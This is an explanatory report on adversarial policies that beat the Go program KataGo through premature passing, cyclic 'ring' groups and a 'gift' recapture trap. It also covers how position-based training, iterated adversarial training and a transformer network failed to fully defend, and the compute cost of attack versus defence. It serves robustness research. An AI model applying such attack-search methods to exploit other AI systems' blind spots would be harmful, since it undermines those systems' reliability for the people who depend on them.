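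The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They describe KataGo with this rule as about as strong as before. But it won only 917 of 2,000 games against the version without the rule, and chance alone would very rarely produce a result that far below half. The rule probably reduced playing strength a little, by about 29 points on the Elo rating scale. (On this scale, a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of games.)

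Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the protected version. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the inner group in time, but it estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

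The second adversary won 97% of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a move can take more than an hour. More search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because until then it relies on the same mistaken win estimates.

The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

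### Why rings of stones are hard

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in comments on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network can pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but if it forms a ring, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have 12 and seem safe.

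Wu estimates that large rings in danger occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. He is over 70% confident in the general idea.

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake in KataGo's activations. They compared a position containing a ring with the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations in layer 25 were fairly similar, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Those channels differed in a similar way between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. This links the channels to the weakness, and they might be a good starting point for a detector, but Wang and colleagues didn't build one.

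### Starting games from losing positions

KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of these games to start from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more ring positions.

Wu had used this approach before. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of training in which about 70% of KataGo's games started from a classic Go problem that other programs had failed to solve.

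Training on the new games worked well against the known attack. According to the project page *Early adversarial training*, by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 games at 32 visits.

But further training made the adversary effective again. The next table shows this contest across four KataGo networks. Compute is in GPU-days, meaning days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The last column is the adversary's total training compute, including that of the earlier adversaries it started from, as a fraction of KataGo's total training compute.

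| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search | New training for the attack | Total attack cost relative to KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 293 | 9% |

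Every attack in the table uses a ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to build rings, and it learned a different attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

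In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training games. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring (last row of the table).

### Did the added games make KataGo weaker?

The official networks remained superhuman throughout. At 64 visits, Tseng and colleagues estimate ratings of 3,951 for the December 2023 network and 3,967 for the May 2024 network, compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human.

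These estimates don't isolate the effect of the added games, because more than 99% of the training was unrelated to the attack and may have hidden a small loss. Comparisons across 2023 are even less informative, because KataGo switched that year to a network design that *Releases* describes as faster to train and more effective. Isolating the effect would require a second training run that differed only in leaving out the ring positions. A large loss seems unlikely with so few added games.

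Playing strength, like average reward, barely reflects rare failures. If dangerous rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, even a repair that turned every loss in those games into a win would add less than about 0.7 Elo points.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the updated KataGo. Tseng and colleagues started from the June 2022 network and ran nine rounds. When KataGo was being trained, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

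They chose this mixture to protect ordinary play. KataGo learns from both sides of a game against itself but only from its own side against the adversary, so the 82% of games that were self-play supplied about 90% of the training data. In preliminary tests, lowering that share to 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker, while raising it to 95% or more slowed its progress against the attack.

At 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. But the ninth version lost 59% of games at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536 visits, to a final adversary trained against it.

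Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had no contact with the intermediate versions. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The final adversary, which built on all the earlier rounds, showed that more search did not make KataGo nearly safe, though a tester who had tried only the other two might have concluded that it did.

This defence reduced normal performance. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of games against the ninth version, whose estimated rating was 107 points lower. The ninth version was still far stronger than any human, so testing it against human players would probably not have revealed the drop.

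Perfect play in Go is robust, so the loss of strength must come from the limits of the network or its training. The games against the adversary may have caused it, but Tseng and colleagues also turned off several features of KataGo's usual training, such as handicap games. They don't report results for a network given the same further training without an adversary, which would have separated the two causes.

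### A different kind of network

If Wu's explanation is right, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly might handle rings better. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo with a vision transformer, which can do this, and trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimate that the training would take 563 GPU-days with an efficient set-up, but theirs was inefficient and used more than twice that.

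The transformer was much weaker for the same amount of search. It needed 32,768 visits to come close to the best human rating, 512 times as many as the December 2023 network needed to exceed it. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. Later versions of KataGo also support transformers, so this early attempt is a poor guide to how well transformers can play.

In its one loss, the transformer misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers corrected by adding positions from that opening to the training games. The transformer had trained without those positions.

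The new network was also vulnerable to rings. The original adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without any further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning although Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered its estimate for White to 2%, which was correct.

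Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The rarity of dangerous rings in self-play remains a plausible cause, since it affects both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to punish its own mistakes.

### Why the defences didn't carry over

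Training on known attacks seems to change the network's evaluations mostly in positions close to those it trained on. This may explain both why KataGo kept its strength and why the training failed against new attacks. Ordinary games rarely come near a dangerous ring, so ordinary play hardly changes. But a ring with a different shape or a different group inside it may be far enough from the training positions that KataGo still makes the old mistake.

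The attacks fit this explanation. Before the February 2024 update, the strongest ring adversary built almost the same inner group in every game. The positions added in the update nearly stopped it, but the next adversary won with a bigger group. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can defend against one of these rings can defend against nearly all of them, but the networks had to learn each variation separately.

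The results also depend on which adversary a tester uses, as they did for the walking robot's repairs. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never trained against that network. The ring adversary, which had trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5% against the ninth version.

Completely fixing the weakness to rings wouldn't have prevented the gift attack, because that attack doesn't involve a ring. A detector based on the channels in layer 26 might have missed it for the same reason.

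### What the attacker's cost says about progress

Tseng and colleagues report the computing used for each attack as a share of all the computing that went into KataGo. This share has stayed between 9% and 13% for the ring attacks on official networks, and was 6% for the gift attack. These figures are only upper limits on the computing a successful attack needs.

The share can make a network look easier or harder to attack than it is. Most of KataGo's training went into general playing strength rather than defence. Its total training compute nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, so an attack that still took 2,223 GPU-days would have fallen from 10% of the total to 5% without KataGo becoming any easier to beat. For the transformer, the share is 467% because the adversary's total includes all its earlier training against the older network. That makes the transformer look extremely hard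 to attack, but the adversary's additional training took less compute than training the transformer did.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo took 282, so the attack used 18 times as much compute as the defence. The imbalance was similar for the official KataGo network, which used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to games from ring and gift positions, the defence took about 24 GPU-days, while the attack that then beat it took 293.

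Defending against a known attack is therefore easy, but an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that faster ways of finding attacks would make this more practical.

The official defence does not seem to be getting close to that point, since new attacks have needed less training rather than more. The additional training fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293, while the win rate at 4,096 visits rose. Better training settings probably explain part of the fall. The last adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with its predecessor's 27%, even though it had trained against a different network.

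To measure progress properly, a tester would fix the win rate and the number of visits, then record the least compute needed to train a successful attack on each new network, both from scratch and starting from the best earlier adversary. In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.
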